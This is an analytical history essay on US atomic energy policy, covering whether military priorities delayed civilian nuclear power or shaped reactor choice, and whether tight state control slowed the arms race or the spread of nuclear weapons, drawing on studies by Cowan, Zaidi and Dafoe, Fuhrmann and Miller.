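Touran reports that by the time President Eisenhower took office in 1953, four industrial teams had proposed joint ventures with the AEC. One popular plan was a "dual-purpose" reactor, which would make electricity to sell to the public and plutonium to sell to the government for bombs. Lawrence Hafstad, the AEC's head of reactor development, rejected the idea that year. The government's own plants were making enough plutonium, so he thought it was "too late" for dual-purpose reactors and too early for reactors that made only power.

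The plan shows that the companies were ready to build power stations if the weapons programme would buy the plutonium the stations produced. Military demand had crowded out civilian power in the late 1940s, but by 1953 military purchases might have made it profitable.

Congress replaced the Act on August 30, 1954 (U.S. Congress, 1954). Under the new law, companies could own reactors if the AEC granted them construction permits and operating licences, and they could challenge its decisions at hearings and in court. The government still owned the fissile material and leased it out. Restricted Data still included information on producing energy, but the AEC could clear companies to see it and was declassifying more of it. The AEC now had to both promote and regulate the industry.

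Companies responded quickly, with help from the AEC, which offered to supply fuel for seven years, charging only for what a reactor used up, and to give limited financial assistance. Touran lists four proposals by the spring of 1955, from groups in Chicago, Detroit, Massachusetts and Nebraska, each for a plant of between 75 and 180 megawatts. Strauss, by then the chairman, expected a fifth, but it never came.

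This is the closest thing to a test of the 1946 restrictions, and the result is mixed. Four proposals within a year suggest that the old law had been holding somebody back. The Chicago group later built its station, Dresden, without federal construction money, so at least some of the demand did not depend on subsidy. But four proposals is few for the world's largest economy, and the AEC had to offer inducements to get them.

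Some politicians thought private industry was too slow and wanted the state to do more. In 1956 Senator Albert Gore Sr. and Representative Chet Holifield sponsored a bill under which the AEC would have built power reactors on its own sites. The Eisenhower administration, the AEC and private industry all opposed it, according to Touran, and the House voted it down. Some other governments used their monopoly powers to build power stations. The US government concentrated on weapons while it had its monopoly, and its officials later preferred on principle to leave electricity to companies.

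Even after companies gained the right to own reactors, many did not want to own one until the state took on most of the risk. This was a further obstacle, and it had little to do with the monopoly. Insurers would cover a reactor accident for only about $60 million, and companies feared that a bad one would bankrupt them. In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which added up to $500 million of government money per accident and capped the owners' total liability at the sum of the two.

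Government ownership of fuel was the last of the main 1946 restrictions to end. In January 1964 President Lyndon Johnson announced that the country would cut its production of enriched uranium by a quarter and shut down four plutonium reactors, to avoid stockpiling more than it needed. In August he signed a law that let private companies own fissile material. The government gave up its exclusive ownership at about the time it stopped needing all the material it could make. It kept the enrichment plants, so an American utility could buy its own uranium but still had to pay the AEC to enrich it.

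## Did military needs choose the reactors that civilians inherited?

When Congress allowed companies to own reactors in 1954, the Navy already had a submarine reactor running in Idaho. It was a light-water reactor, which uses ordinary water both to slow the neutrons and to carry away the heat. Light-water reactors now generate most of the world's nuclear electricity. Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, argues that this is largely because the US Navy adopted the design early and developed it heavily, and that other designs may have been better.

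Cowan's argument concerns which kind of reactor utilities got, and most of his evidence has no bearing on when they got it. His argument is therefore separate from the claim that military work delayed nuclear electricity. The Navy could have brought power stations forward by years and still left utilities with a poor design, or delayed them without affecting the design.

### How a head start can decide the winner

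Cowan took his theory from the economist Brian Arthur. In *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983), Arthur imagines two technologies that do the same job. Buyers arrive one at a time, choose whichever technology gives them the higher return at that moment, and keep it. With many products, popularity raises costs. Good dam sites run out, for example, so hydroelectric power gets more expensive as it spreads, and rivals keep a share of the market. Arthur was interested in the opposite case, called increasing returns, in which every purchase makes a technology better for the next buyer because its builders learn from experience.

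Suppose some buyers lean towards technology A. To them, A is worth *a* plus *r* for each earlier purchase of A, and B is worth *b* plus *r* for each earlier purchase of B, where *a* is larger than *b*. These buyers will still choose B once its lead exceeds (*a* − *b*)/*r*. Buyers who lean towards B will likewise choose A once its lead is large enough. If both kinds of buyer arrive in random order, the lead fluctuates until it crosses one of these thresholds. After that, everyone buys the leading technology and its lead can only grow, which is called lock-in.

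Puffert's *Path Dependence* gives a numerical example of two technologies competing for buyers. Each group of buyers values its favourite at 10 and the alternative at 8, and a technology's value rises by 1 for every ten purchases. Once one technology leads by more than twenty purchases, all later buyers choose it. Chance determines which technology gains that lead.

Chance mattered less in the nuclear case, because one early customer was large and had unusual needs. A smaller example, with invented numbers, shows the effect such a customer can have. Every utility values a light-water reactor at 10 and a gas-graphite reactor at 12, plus 1 for each earlier unit of the same type. A gas-graphite reactor uses graphite to slow the neutrons and a gas to carry away the heat.

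| Reactors already built (illustrative) | Next buyer's payoff from light water | Next buyer's payoff from gas-graphite |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 12 |
| Five naval light-water reactors | 15 | 12 |
| The same five, plus ten civilian light-water reactors | 25 | 12 |

Without the Navy, the first utility would have chosen gas-graphite, and so would every utility after it. Because five naval reactors were already in service, the first utility chose light water, and light water's advantage grew with each order. A subsidy of slightly more than 3 would have led the first utility to choose gas-graphite instead. Ten orders later, the subsidy would have had to exceed 13, which is why Arthur thinks small subsidies can't undo lock-in.

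The utilities in this example are better off than if the Navy had never built a reactor. The first gets 15 instead of 12, and each later one also gets 3 more than it would have got from gas-graphite. They lose out only if gas-graphite had more room to improve. If it gained 2 per unit instead of 1, the fifth utility would have got 20 from it without naval reactors, but gets 19 from light water, and the loss grows with each later utility. So showing that the Navy harmed civilian power requires knowing how good the other reactors would have become.

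Puffert reports an objection from the economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis. They argue that if people can foresee that a neglected technology would be better, its owner can sell the first units below cost and recover the money later. This can't happen in Arthur's model, where nobody owns either technology. Puffert replies that the strategy depends on foresight, which people have little of when a technology is new.

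The reactors that makers sold below cost were light-water ones. The Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) finds that General Electric and Westinghouse lost heavily on 14 early plants whose prices they had guaranteed. These discounts widened the lead that the Navy had given light-water reactors.

### From a submarine to Shippingport

Hyman Rickover, a Navy captain and electrical engineer, was the person most responsible for that lead. According to American Heritage's *A Demonstration At Shippingport*, the Navy sent him to Oak Ridge after the war to study the Daniels pile, the small civilian power reactor that the AEC later dropped. He lost interest once he saw that it would not fit inside a submarine.

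Alvin Weinberg and his colleagues at Oak Ridge suggested water instead. According to *Nuclear Reactor Development History* (Touran, 2020), they did so because neutrons travel only a fifth as far in water as in graphite, which would allow a compact reactor, and because sailors already knew how to work with water and steam. Engineers from the cancelled Daniels project joined the work. In the resulting design, the pressurized water reactor, high pressure keeps water liquid above 500 degrees Fahrenheit as it passes through the core. This water then heats a separate supply, whose steam drives a turbine.

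Rickover also developed a competing reactor cooled by liquid sodium, and Touran thinks he preferred it at first because it promised higher efficiency and silent pumps. But sodium leaked in the prototype and then in the submarine *Seawolf*, and the Navy eventually gave *Seawolf* a pressurized water reactor. *Nautilus*, the first submarine with a water-cooled reactor, had gone to sea in January 1955. The Navy did compare designs, but for use in submarines. It needed a small, reliable machine and would pay almost any price for one, whereas a utility has plenty of room and cares a great deal about price.

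The design reached civilians after a budget cut ended plans to use it in an aircraft carrier. According to American Heritage, Eisenhower's budget officials cut the carrier reactor and the AEC's civilian proposals in early 1953. The AEC and its allies in Congress saved a version of the carrier reactor by turning it into a power station on land, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, with Rickover in charge. Cowan adds that the AEC had wanted to do more research first. Rickover had wanted the carrier, but accepted the power station as a fallback that would teach him something useful for a later ship.

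A Pittsburgh utility, Duquesne Light, offered the site, the turbine and $5 million towards the reactor. Its chairman later said the main attraction was clean air, because local objections to smoke were holding up the company's next coal plant. Shippingport began generating in December 1957 and soon reached its full 60 megawatts. The plant cost $84 million against a budget of $47.7 million, and research and development cost another $36 million. Its electricity cost 55 to 60 mills (tenths of a cent) per kilowatt-hour to produce, when power from other fuels typically cost 4 to 8 mills in the eastern states. The AEC sold the electricity to Duquesne for 8 mills per kilowatt-hour.

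No utility would have picked the design on those figures, but Shippingport and the naval programme gave the industry a new fuel, uranium oxide, and suppliers who could make the pumps, valves and zirconium that a water-cooled reactor needs. According to Cowan, the Navy's programme had launched 13 nuclear ships by the end of 1960 and had 33 more under construction. General Electric and Westinghouse had by then finished or begun eight power reactors. The invented example includes five naval units, which is, if anything, an underestimate.

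Some light-water development was civilian from the start. Argonne National Laboratory designed the boiling water reactor, in which water boils inside the core, specifically to make cheaper electricity. General Electric then built a test reactor in California entirely with its own money. Yet Touran notes that the boiling water reactor could use most of the fuel and materials work already done for the pressurized type. At the time, three of General Electric's four nuclear departments worked on plutonium, submarines or aircraft.

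The bomb programme also influenced which reactors civilians inherited. A light-water reactor needs enriched fuel because ordinary water absorbs too many neutrons for natural uranium to keep a chain reaction going in it. American utilities could get that fuel because the AEC had built enrichment plants for weapons.

### Britain and Canada

The gas-cooled reactor, light water's main early rival, also had a military past. Calder Hall, Britain's plutonium-making station, began supplying electricity to the public in 1956, a year before Shippingport. It used natural uranium fuel, a graphite core and carbon dioxide coolant. An article on path dependence in Nuclear Engineering International argues that the need for plutonium favoured gas-cooled and heavy-water reactors in the first years of nuclear power, because operators could refuel them without shutting down. Weapons makers prefer to remove fuel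 early, before less suitable kinds of plutonium build up. The article also says gas-cooled reactors looked likely to dominate at the time.

Armed forces therefore backed both leading designs, gas-graphite for plutonium and light water for engines. This supports the idea that military needs determined which designs were available to civilians. It is weaker evidence that a military head start decides which design wins, because gas-graphite also had one and still lost to light water.

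Cowan attributes the reversal mostly to politics and salesmanship. American subsidies to European buyers covered only reactor types already tested in the United States. In 1963 General Electric promised electricity at 4 mills from a station at Oyster Creek, New Jersey, 60% below the AEC's estimate from the previous year, and American utilities ordered 13 stations between 1962 and 1965. European governments took these orders as proof that light water worked, and American utilities were encouraged in turn when Europeans gave up their own gas-graphite reactors.

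Hardly anyone had experience with large light-water reactors when utilities began ordering them. In 1968 the largest one with a full year of operation produced 200 megawatts, while the average reactor ordered that year was to produce 926. In Arthur's basic model, buyers choose the leading technology because past purchases have improved it, but utilities in the 1960s were paying for improvements they expected and had not yet seen. Arthur allows for this, and thinks that expectations with little basis can fulfil themselves. But the utilities' reliance on expectations shifts some of the responsibility from Rickover to the reactor makers' sales departments.

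Cowan singles out Canada as the exception to military priority. Canada had no bomb programme of its own and no nuclear navy, and it developed the Candu, a power reactor that used heavy water and natural uranium. Heavy-water reactors are good at making plutonium, as Nuclear Engineering International points out, but this does not show that Canada chose the design for that purpose.

Canada is the closest available comparison, and it did not choose light-water reactors. But it is only one country, and it had a practical reason for its choice that had little to do with which reactor was best in general. Canada had no enrichment plant, and a reactor that runs on natural uranium does not need one.

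### Was light water the worse choice?

Cowan's main evidence is the load factor, the electricity a plant actually produces as a share of what it would produce at full power all year. Up to 1987, heavy-water reactors had better load factors than light-water ones. These averages don't adjust for differences in regulation between countries. When Cowan counts each country once instead of each reactor, light water looks much better because of excellent results in Belgium and Sweden, but heavy water stays ahead.

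He also compares costs using figures from Ontario, whose public utility ran most of the Candus. He has to give two estimates, a higher one that uses the world average load factor and a lower one that assumes any plant would have run more of the time under Ontario's management. Some of heavy water's apparent advantage may therefore be due to how well Ontario ran its plants.

Engineers narrowed the field very early. By Cowan's account, they were considering about 100 designs in 1955 and about 12 in 1958. The Shippingport reactor had only just started up, so they rejected most of the designs on the basis of calculations. A 1954 summary that Cowan cites put boiling water at 6.4 mills per kilowatt-hour, a fast breeder at 6.5, pressurized water at 6.8 and a sodium-graphite reactor at 10.3, with a warning that even the gap between the lowest and highest figures might be within the margin of error.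 Still, these estimates count against the view that only the Navy could have wanted light water, because they put both light-water designs among the cheapest options for a power station.

Cowan admits that nobody can prove light water inferior. He defines the superior technology as the one that would have brought the greatest net benefit if it had survived, and only one did, so the benefits of the others can't be observed. He argues that light water was probably worse than the best alternative, and that its dominance is not evidence to the contrary. The second claim is much easier to accept than the first.

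The usual objection is that Americans did try the alternatives, and the alternatives broke. Touran describes several that the AEC helped to pay for after 1954:

- At Hallam, Nebraska, engineers built a 75-megawatt sodium-graphite reactor after practising with full-size equipment in hot sodium. The metal around the graphite ruptured, the graphite swelled and blocked the coolant, and the local utility declined to buy the plant.
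- The reactor at Piqua, Ohio, used an organic liquid as its coolant, which left deposits of carbon that jammed the fuel and control rods.
- Several reactors heated their steam a second time inside the core to gain efficiency. Corrosion and erosion ruined the results.

These were real engineering failures and should not be explained away by a theory of lock-in. But Shippingport also had a rough start. Four steam generators leaked, valves drifted open, and pieces of metal broke loose and lodged in the turbine. Light water survived a bad first plant because someone was ready to pay for another, and that successor, the Yankee plant in Massachusetts, came in 23% below its projected capital cost.

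The value of another attempt is uncertain. Cowan cites an estimate that finishing a first plant cut the cost of later ones by 12%, and finishing a second cut it by a further 4%. If the savings from experience shrank that quickly, a rival would have needed only a few plants to catch up, though even a few would have been very expensive.

Britain did try gas-cooled reactors repeatedly, with disappointing results. The second generation was expensive to build, although Cowan notes that it had been very reliable since the mid-1980s. A sceptical blog post, Crooked Timber's *Paper reactors and paper tigers* (2025), makes a similar point about pebble-bed reactors, which hold their uranium in balls of graphite. The design goes back to the 1940s, and Germany ran one for 21 years, but it was not widely adopted.

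State control contributed more directly to a later narrowing of reactor designs. According to Rofer (2015), in *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?*, Milton Shaw, a protégé of Rickover who had led the Shippingport team, took over the AEC's reactor research in 1964. Around 1968 he put all its money into a sodium-cooled breeder and abandoned the other designs, apparently after little discussion with the laboratories' senior scientists. Rofer, who worked at Los Alamos when its reactor division closed, thinks Shaw ran the research programme as if it were a naval project. Government laboratories were doing nearly all the main reactor research at the time, so one official could end several lines of work at once. The breeder failed, which left light-water reactors with even less competition.

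### Did military work delay civilian power?

The evidence on timing mostly suggests that military work sped up civilian nuclear power. The first large nuclear stations in Britain and the United States grew out of military projects, and it is hard to see who would have paid for the fuel, metals and pumps at Shippingport if the Navy had not needed similar ones. When President Truman laid the keel of *Nautilus* in 1952, he called it a paradox that most progress towards peaceful atomic energy had come "under the pressure of military necessity".

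In 1950 the AEC turned its civilian power reactor project at West Milton into a submarine project, partly because relations with the Soviet Union were worsening, though Touran notes that the civilian goal had also proved harder than expected. In June of that year the president of Monsanto, Charles Thomas, proposed that industry build and run nuclear power plants with its own capital, and other firms soon made similar proposals. The AEC responded by inviting companies to study designs, but more than four years passed before Congress let a company own a reactor. The law caused that wait, not the Navy's need for engines. A looser law in 1950 might have led to a civilian reactor sooner, quite possibly a light-water one, since naval contractors already knew how to build that type.

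The claim that military use delayed civilian power is weak, at least for the naval programme. There is a fairly strong case that military use shaped the kind of reactor civilians got, but it is unknown whether they got a worse one as a result.

### New attempts at the alternatives

Designs other than light water are getting another chance in the United States. In 2025 President Trump ordered a pilot programme to get at least three advanced reactors to a self-sustaining chain reaction by July 4, 2026, and the Department of Energy (2026) announced that weekend that a fourth had done so. The first was Mark-0, a small reactor cooled by sodium-filled pipes, from a company founded in 2023. Patel (2026), in *Antares Mark-0 Becomes First Advanced Nuclear Reactor to Achieve Criticality*, quotes the director of the Idaho laboratory, who called it the first novel design to reach this stage there in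 over 50 years. He also stressed that it ran at essentially zero power and made no electricity. The test shows that a new design can get started quickly when the government wants it to, but it does not yet show what such a reactor would cost.

A larger test is under way in Wyoming, where TerraPower, a company backed by Bill Gates, is building Natrium, a 345-megawatt sodium-cooled reactor. Natrium has the first construction permit that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which took over licensing from the AEC, has issued for a commercial reactor other than a light-water one, according to World Nuclear News' *Bechtel steps away from TerraPower project* (2026). Construction officially began in April 2026. The main contractor, Bechtel, left the project in September, but TerraPower still plans to start operating the reactor in 2031, according to Bleizeffer's *Lead contractor pulls out of Gates’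 Natrium nuclear power plant project* (2026).

If Natrium turns out to be expensive, believers in lock-in will reasonably reply that a first plant always compares badly with a mature design. The third or fourth plant, if anyone orders one, would be a better test. A 2025 lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare suggests that a new reactor type could cost less than light-water reactors if builders can leave out a large component, such as the containment building, or make the whole reactor in a factory.

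New designs also need early buyers who will accept high prices, and Nuclear Engineering International names niche markets as one way out of lock-in. Some of those buyers are again military. Antares, the maker of Mark-0, expects its first deployments to be for defence and space customers in 2028. According to the MIT lecture, the only reactors ever built entirely in a factory are naval ones, and there is very little public data on them.

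## Did tight control slow the arms race and the spread of the bomb?

In 1946, while Congress was writing the Atomic Energy Act, the United States offered, on certain conditions, to give up its atomic monopoly and place the most dangerous parts of the technology under the United Nations. The UN plan was about as strict as the Act, but under it no single government would have controlled the bomb. The offer is therefore the best available evidence on whether the trouble with the 1946 monopoly was that it was strict or that it was national.

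### A monopoly for the United Nations

In January 1946 the secretary of state, James Byrnes, set up a committee under his deputy Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal, later of the AEC. They recruited consultants, and Oppenheimer drafted most of what became the Acheson-Lilienthal report. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), a study of the episode from the Centre for the Governance of AI, calls the report the most detailed American proposal of the period.

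The consultants believed that inspection alone would fail. An enrichment plant can serve power stations or bombs, so inspectors at a national plant would have to guess what its owner meant to do next. The consultants proposed that an Atomic Development Authority, rather than governments, own every mine, refinery and factory for fissile material. The Authority would also run reactors, and laboratories that would study both weapons and peaceful uses. Any government that built its own enrichment plant would then be breaking the rules, whatever it said the plant was for.

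Countries could still have their own power stations, which the authority would license and inspect. The authority would supply fuel "denatured" with an added isotope meant to make it useless for bombs. Oppenheimer suggested this technique, but he was wrong to rely on it. The plan allowed this much civilian power partly because of that technical mistake, and a real authority might have had to become much stricter.

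The consultants also wanted the authority's plants spread across countries in a "strategic balance". If the arrangement collapsed, each great power would have some of the plants on its own soil, so none would begin the next arms race far behind.

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom conservatives in Congress trusted, to present the plan at the UN. Baruch changed it substantially before presenting it in June. A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, offered a rival plan.

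| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines and plants | The authority owns them all | The authority owns only the dangerous ones, and private firms can mine and refine | Governments keep them |
| First steps | Both sides disclose information in stages | A survey of Soviet resources | The United States destroys its bombs within three months |
| American bombs | Handed over last, with no date for ending production | Handed over last | Banned at once |
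| Punishment | Little detail | "Immediate, swift, and sure", with no veto in the Security Council | Each country's own courts, and the veto stays |

Henry Wallace, Truman's secretary of commerce, saw the problem with Baruch's sequence. He wrote that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, because the Americans did not know how far its research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. Baruch wanted the Soviet Union to disclose both before the United States gave up anything. The United States could then have abandoned the agreement and kept a list of Soviet mines and factories. Gromyko's sequence was just as one-sided, because the United States would have had to disarm before anyone could check what Soviet scientists were doing.

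Baruch made the veto his main public issue, although Wallace and others pointed out that the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the others would have to decide whether to go to war, whatever the voting rule. In December 1946 ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which everyone understood as a veto.

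Zaidi and Dafoe consider the failure "overdetermined", meaning that it had more than enough causes. The hardest cause to remove was a conflict between openness and safety. Inspections thorough enough to reassure Washington would have revealed the locations of all Soviet plants to a country that could bomb them. Stalin opposed foreign inspectors anyway, and after August 1945 he was committed to building a bomb. Many American officials thought they could not defend Europe without atomic weapons once the army had gone home. By mid-1946 both governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his own bomb.

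If this is right, international control was not a realistic option, and Congress could not have saved it by passing a looser domestic law. But the fight over the domestic law did some harm, because the scientists who had campaigned for international control spent much of 1946 arguing about whether soldiers or civilians should run the American programme.

### Secrecy in Washington

Zaidi and Dafoe think secrecy made cooperation harder, and their best evidence is its effect on American officials. General Groves, the head of the Manhattan Project, decided who could know what. From November 1945 he usually said the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who had directed American wartime science, had advised in 1944 that other countries could catch up within four years. Security rules kept them and the physicist Leo Szilard from arguing this effectively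 inside the government.

Groves's confidence rested partly on a secret Anglo-American scheme to buy up the world's uranium. In December 1945 he claimed that the scheme controlled 97% of world output. It was more ambitious than any export control, since it was meant to leave the Soviet Union with no good ore to buy from anyone. But Groves underestimated how much ore the Soviet Union could find, and few people could question his reasoning because the scheme was secret. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

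Groves persuaded Truman that the American monopoly on the bomb would last twenty years. This gave Truman little reason to make painful concessions, and it probably reduced whatever chance there was of an American compromise. Even if Truman had been better informed, he would still have had to deal with Stalin, and he might not have been more conciliatory. Several American generals wanted to attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that overconfidence about the monopoly dampened such talk, and that accurate news of Soviet progress could have set off a war.

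Secrecy also kept the armed forces from planning sensibly. In January 1946 one group of military planners chose 17 Soviet cities as targets and assumed it would have 196 bombs, counting reserves. At the end of that year the United States had fewer than ten.

### Did the monopoly provoke rivals?

The Soviet bomb program began before the American monopoly, which counts against the idea that the monopoly caused it. Soviet scientists started work during the war, and spies such as the physicist Klaus Fuchs passed them information from inside the Manhattan Project. Stalin sped the work up after Hiroshima, a year before Congress passed the Act. He was alarmed by the weapon and the country that had it, and he would have faced both under a looser American law.

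Some of the help he received was public. Days after Hiroshima the US government released the Smyth Report, a semi-technical history of the project, and the Soviet secret police had 30,000 copies of a translation printed. Groves had supported publication, partly to set a limit on what anyone could say about the project. The first edition mentioned that the plutonium reactors at Hanford had suffered an unexpected "poisoning", in which by-products of fission absorb neutrons and slow the reaction. Groves cut the passage from the second edition. Soviet readers compared the two editions, so the cut drew their attention to the problem.

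These leaks all happened under wartime secrecy, before the AEC existed. They show that even very tight control can fail, but not how well the 1946 rules worked. Those rules may have delayed the Soviet bomb somewhat. In early 1949, American intelligence still thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was mid-1953, according to an essay in Asterisk magazine by Carl Robichaud, who oversees grants on nuclear weapons at Longview Philanthropy. But nobody can say how much of the four-year gap between the first American and Soviet bombs was due to secrecy and how much to the difficulty of building the plants in a country ruined by war.

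The Act had a more direct effect on Britain. British scientists had started the first concerted bomb programme and then joined the Manhattan Project as junior partners. In 1946 Congress cut them off along with everyone else. Britain had already revived its own project after Hiroshima, but the Act took away the option of relying on a joint one. Britain tested a bomb in October 1952.

Strict American control probably did not create an extra nuclear state in Britain's case. Congress allowed close cooperation with Britain on weapons again in 1958, and Britain kept its bombs. The British government evidently wanted its own deterrent even when it could get American help. At most, the cut-off delayed the British bomb and made it more expensive, and it may have given more influence to those in London who distrusted American promises.

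### The size of the arsenals

The number of nuclear warheads in the world peaked at roughly 70,000 in the mid-1980s. The American stockpile began to shrink after 1967, but the Soviet Union kept building. When the Cold War ended, the two countries still had 57,000 between them, according to Asterisk. SIPRI's latest estimate of the world total, for January 2026, is 12,187, more than 80% below the peak.

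Governments owned all of these warheads throughout, both while arsenals grew and during the long decline between 1986 and 2026, so state ownership alone cannot explain the growth. The rules on private industry don't explain it either. The Soviet Union had no private nuclear industry, while American companies could own reactors from 1954, and both countries built tens of thousands of warheads.

Strict domestic control did not slow the arms race, because nobody designed it to. The 1946 Act restricted companies, scientists and foreigners, but left the president free to order as many bombs as he liked. Limits on arsenals came from agreements between governments and from the end of the US-Soviet rivalry. Critics of the monopoly are right that it failed to restrain military use, but the evidence that it drove the race is much weaker. That evidence consists of some bad forecasts in Washington and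 whatever extra suspicion secrecy caused in Moscow, when both sides already had good reasons to fear a conflict.

The limits are now weakening. New START, the treaty that capped American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. SIPRI reports that the world total of nuclear warheads is still falling only because the United States and Russia are dismantling old ones, and they seem to be dismantling fewer each year. The number of warheads available for use rose by about 130 during 2025, to 9,745.

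### Atoms for Peace and the Indian test

The best argument that strict control slowed the spread of the bomb to other countries comes from what happened when the United States relaxed it. In December 1953 President Eisenhower proposed at the UN that the nuclear powers help other countries use atomic energy peacefully. Under this policy, Atoms for Peace, the United States offered reactors, fuel and training to countries that promised not to use them for weapons. The 1954 law authorized the AEC to make these agreements.

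Eisenhower's proposal also led to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which opened in 1957. The agency promotes civilian nuclear technology and runs safeguards, a system of accounts and inspections to check that nobody diverts material to bombs. Governments keep their mines and enrichment plants, and inspectors visit. In 1946, Oppenheimer's group had expected this arrangement to fail and had wanted an international authority to own the mines and plants instead.

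American officials thought that sharing nuclear technology could help them control it. In 1957 the National Security Council argued that American leadership in peaceful uses would make other countries more willing to accept safeguards. A country that wanted American fuel would have to accept the conditions that came with it.

India's first nuclear test showed how weak those conditions were. In the 1950s Canada agreed to supply India with a research reactor and the United States supplied heavy water for the reactor, both on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. India took plutonium from this reactor for the device it exploded in May 1974. It called the device a "peaceful nuclear explosive", which let it deny breaking its word. The officials and scientists who pressed for the test had their own political reasons, as Sagan showed, but without foreign help they would have had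 to wait longer for the plutonium.

Exporters reacted quickly. In 1974 they agreed on a "trigger list" of items they would sell only under IAEA safeguards, and a group of them began the meetings that became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for sensitive exports. In 1978 the United States went further and refused nuclear exports to any country that did not accept safeguards on all its nuclear facilities, including those the country had built itself. The other suppliers adopted the same rule in 1992.

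They were particularly worried about enrichment plants and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel. During the 1970s Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan all tried to buy one or the other, and all said they needed it for electricity. In every case the United States at least partly succeeded in stopping the sale or adding safeguards.

The year after the Indian test, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) listed ten more countries that might build a bomb. Only Pakistan, South Africa and North Korea have built one since. Supporters of strict control would expect this. But during these years the United States was also renewing its promises to defend its allies, and the Soviet Union was suppressing any nuclear ambitions among its own allies. A country that gave up on a bomb in 1977 may have done so because of the export rules, the alliance, or both.

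### Does civilian help lead to bombs?

In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) collected more than 2,000 agreements that pairs of countries signed from 1950 to 2000 to share nuclear technology, materials or knowledge for peaceful purposes. Countries that received such help were more likely to start weapons programmes and more likely to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. Fuhrmann found that this held even for help that looks harmless, such as training scientists, and supported the statistics with short case studies of India and Pakistan.

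Fuhrmann's dissertation, *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy* (2008), on which the article is based, sets out the mechanism. Foreign help gives a country trained people and creates an agency with an interest in nuclear work. A bomb then becomes cheaper to build and gains supporters inside the government. To test this, Fuhrmann used Cox regression, which follows countries over time and estimates how each factor changes the chance that a country without a weapons programme will start one.

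The dissertation also finds that countries already pursuing nuclear weapons were more likely to receive civilian nuclear technology, and that countries that had legally renounced such weapons were less likely to. Suppliers favoured allies and countries that shared an enemy with them. These findings complicate the argument that civilian help leads to weapons programmes, because weapons programmes also attract help, and a dangerous neighbour can make a country want both. Statistical controls can reduce this problem, but it's hard to be sure they remove it.

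In *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, Miller (2017) asked more narrowly whether countries that were running or building power reactors were more likely to seek a bomb. He left out research reactors and cooperation agreements. His main dataset has one entry per country per year from 1954 to 2000. He also compared how often weapons programmes succeeded, how well American intelligence judged them, and how often the United States imposed sanctions.

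| | Power reactor running or under construction | No power reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of starting a weapons programme in a given year | 0.51% | 0.20% |
| Weapons programmes that produced a bomb | 4 of 9 | 3 of 8 |
| US intelligence assessments that underestimated the programme | 14.8% | 51.5% |
| US intelligence assessments that overestimated it | 48.1% | 15.2% |
| Years of seeking a bomb in which the US imposed sanctions | 29% | 8.9% |

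The first row, which seems to contradict Miller's title, rests on only about four weapons programmes (0.51% of 780 country-years). One was Iran's, which began while the war with Iraq had halted work on the country's only power reactor. If Miller counts only countries with an operating reactor, the difference reverses, to 0.17% with a reactor and 0.25% without.

Countries that build power reactors also tend to be richer and more industrial, which makes a bomb easier to build with or without a power industry. Miller therefore used logistic regression to compare the odds of starting a weapons programme in countries with and without an energy programme, holding wealth and industry constant. The odds were 1.4 times as high in countries with an energy programme, which would raise a 0.20% chance per year to about 0.28%, but this result was statistically indistinguishable from no effect. Having an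 industrial base multiplied the odds by 7.24. In seven of Miller's nine main models, the estimated effect of energy programmes was negative.

Miller admits that his tests have limited statistical power because there are so few weapons programmes to study, so he can't rule out a moderate effect. He has stronger evidence against the old assumption that reactors make bombs very likely. By his count, 28 countries ran, built or inherited power reactors between 1945 and 2009 without pursuing a weapon. Argentina is the only country that had a power reactor running before it sought a bomb, and historians dispute whether it really wanted one.

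Miller argues that this happens because a power industry draws attention and creates dependence. Foreign suppliers and inspectors visit constantly, so a secret weapons programme is harder to hide. The intelligence figures support only part of this argument. American analysts were much less likely to miss a programme in a country with power reactors, but they exaggerated such programmes so often that they were right only slightly more often than for countries without reactors. An overestimate may still deter a would-be nuclear state as well as an accurate estimate would.

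Sweden is an example of this dependence. It started its nuclear energy programme in the late 1940s partly to provide plutonium for weapons. But its reactors used American heavy water, and putting that to military use would have violated the spirit of its agreement with Washington. By 1963 Swedish officials had decided that light-water reactors made more financial sense, and these needed enriched uranium from the United States, under American inspection. Sweden also had other reasons to reject the bomb, but by then it could hardly have built one without ruining its electricity plans.

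Taiwan started a nuclear weapons programme and, shortly afterwards, a nuclear power programme. In 1977 its officials met to discuss American demands that it stop the weapons work. Most said Taiwan had to accept, because nuclear stations would soon produce half its electricity and the United States controlled the fuel. South Korea faced similar pressure. Both countries gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s, but they also depended on American military protection, which probably mattered at least as much as the fuel.

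The spread of light-water reactors therefore had an advantage that Cowan's comparison of costs and load factors leaves out. These reactors produce plutonium that is less suited to weapons, and their owners usually depend on a foreign supplier for fuel. American officials understood this and kept enriched uranium cheap in the early 1960s to encourage buyers to choose them. Even if military history left utilities with a worse reactor, that reactor may have done less to spread nuclear weapons.

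Fuhrmann and Miller disagree less than their titles suggest. India's plutonium came from a research reactor, which Fuhrmann counts as a result of foreign help but Miller does not count as part of an energy programme. Israel built its bomb with a French reactor and had no nuclear power industry. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began building a power station. Training and research reactors may make weapons programmes more likely, while a large power industry that depends on imports may make them riskier to pursue.

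Miller's findings also give little support to abolishing controls. The restraints he describes exist because governments imposed safeguards, monitored their customers and threatened to stop selling fuel. He suggests that civilian reactors proved less dangerous than feared partly because the fear led governments to take precautions.

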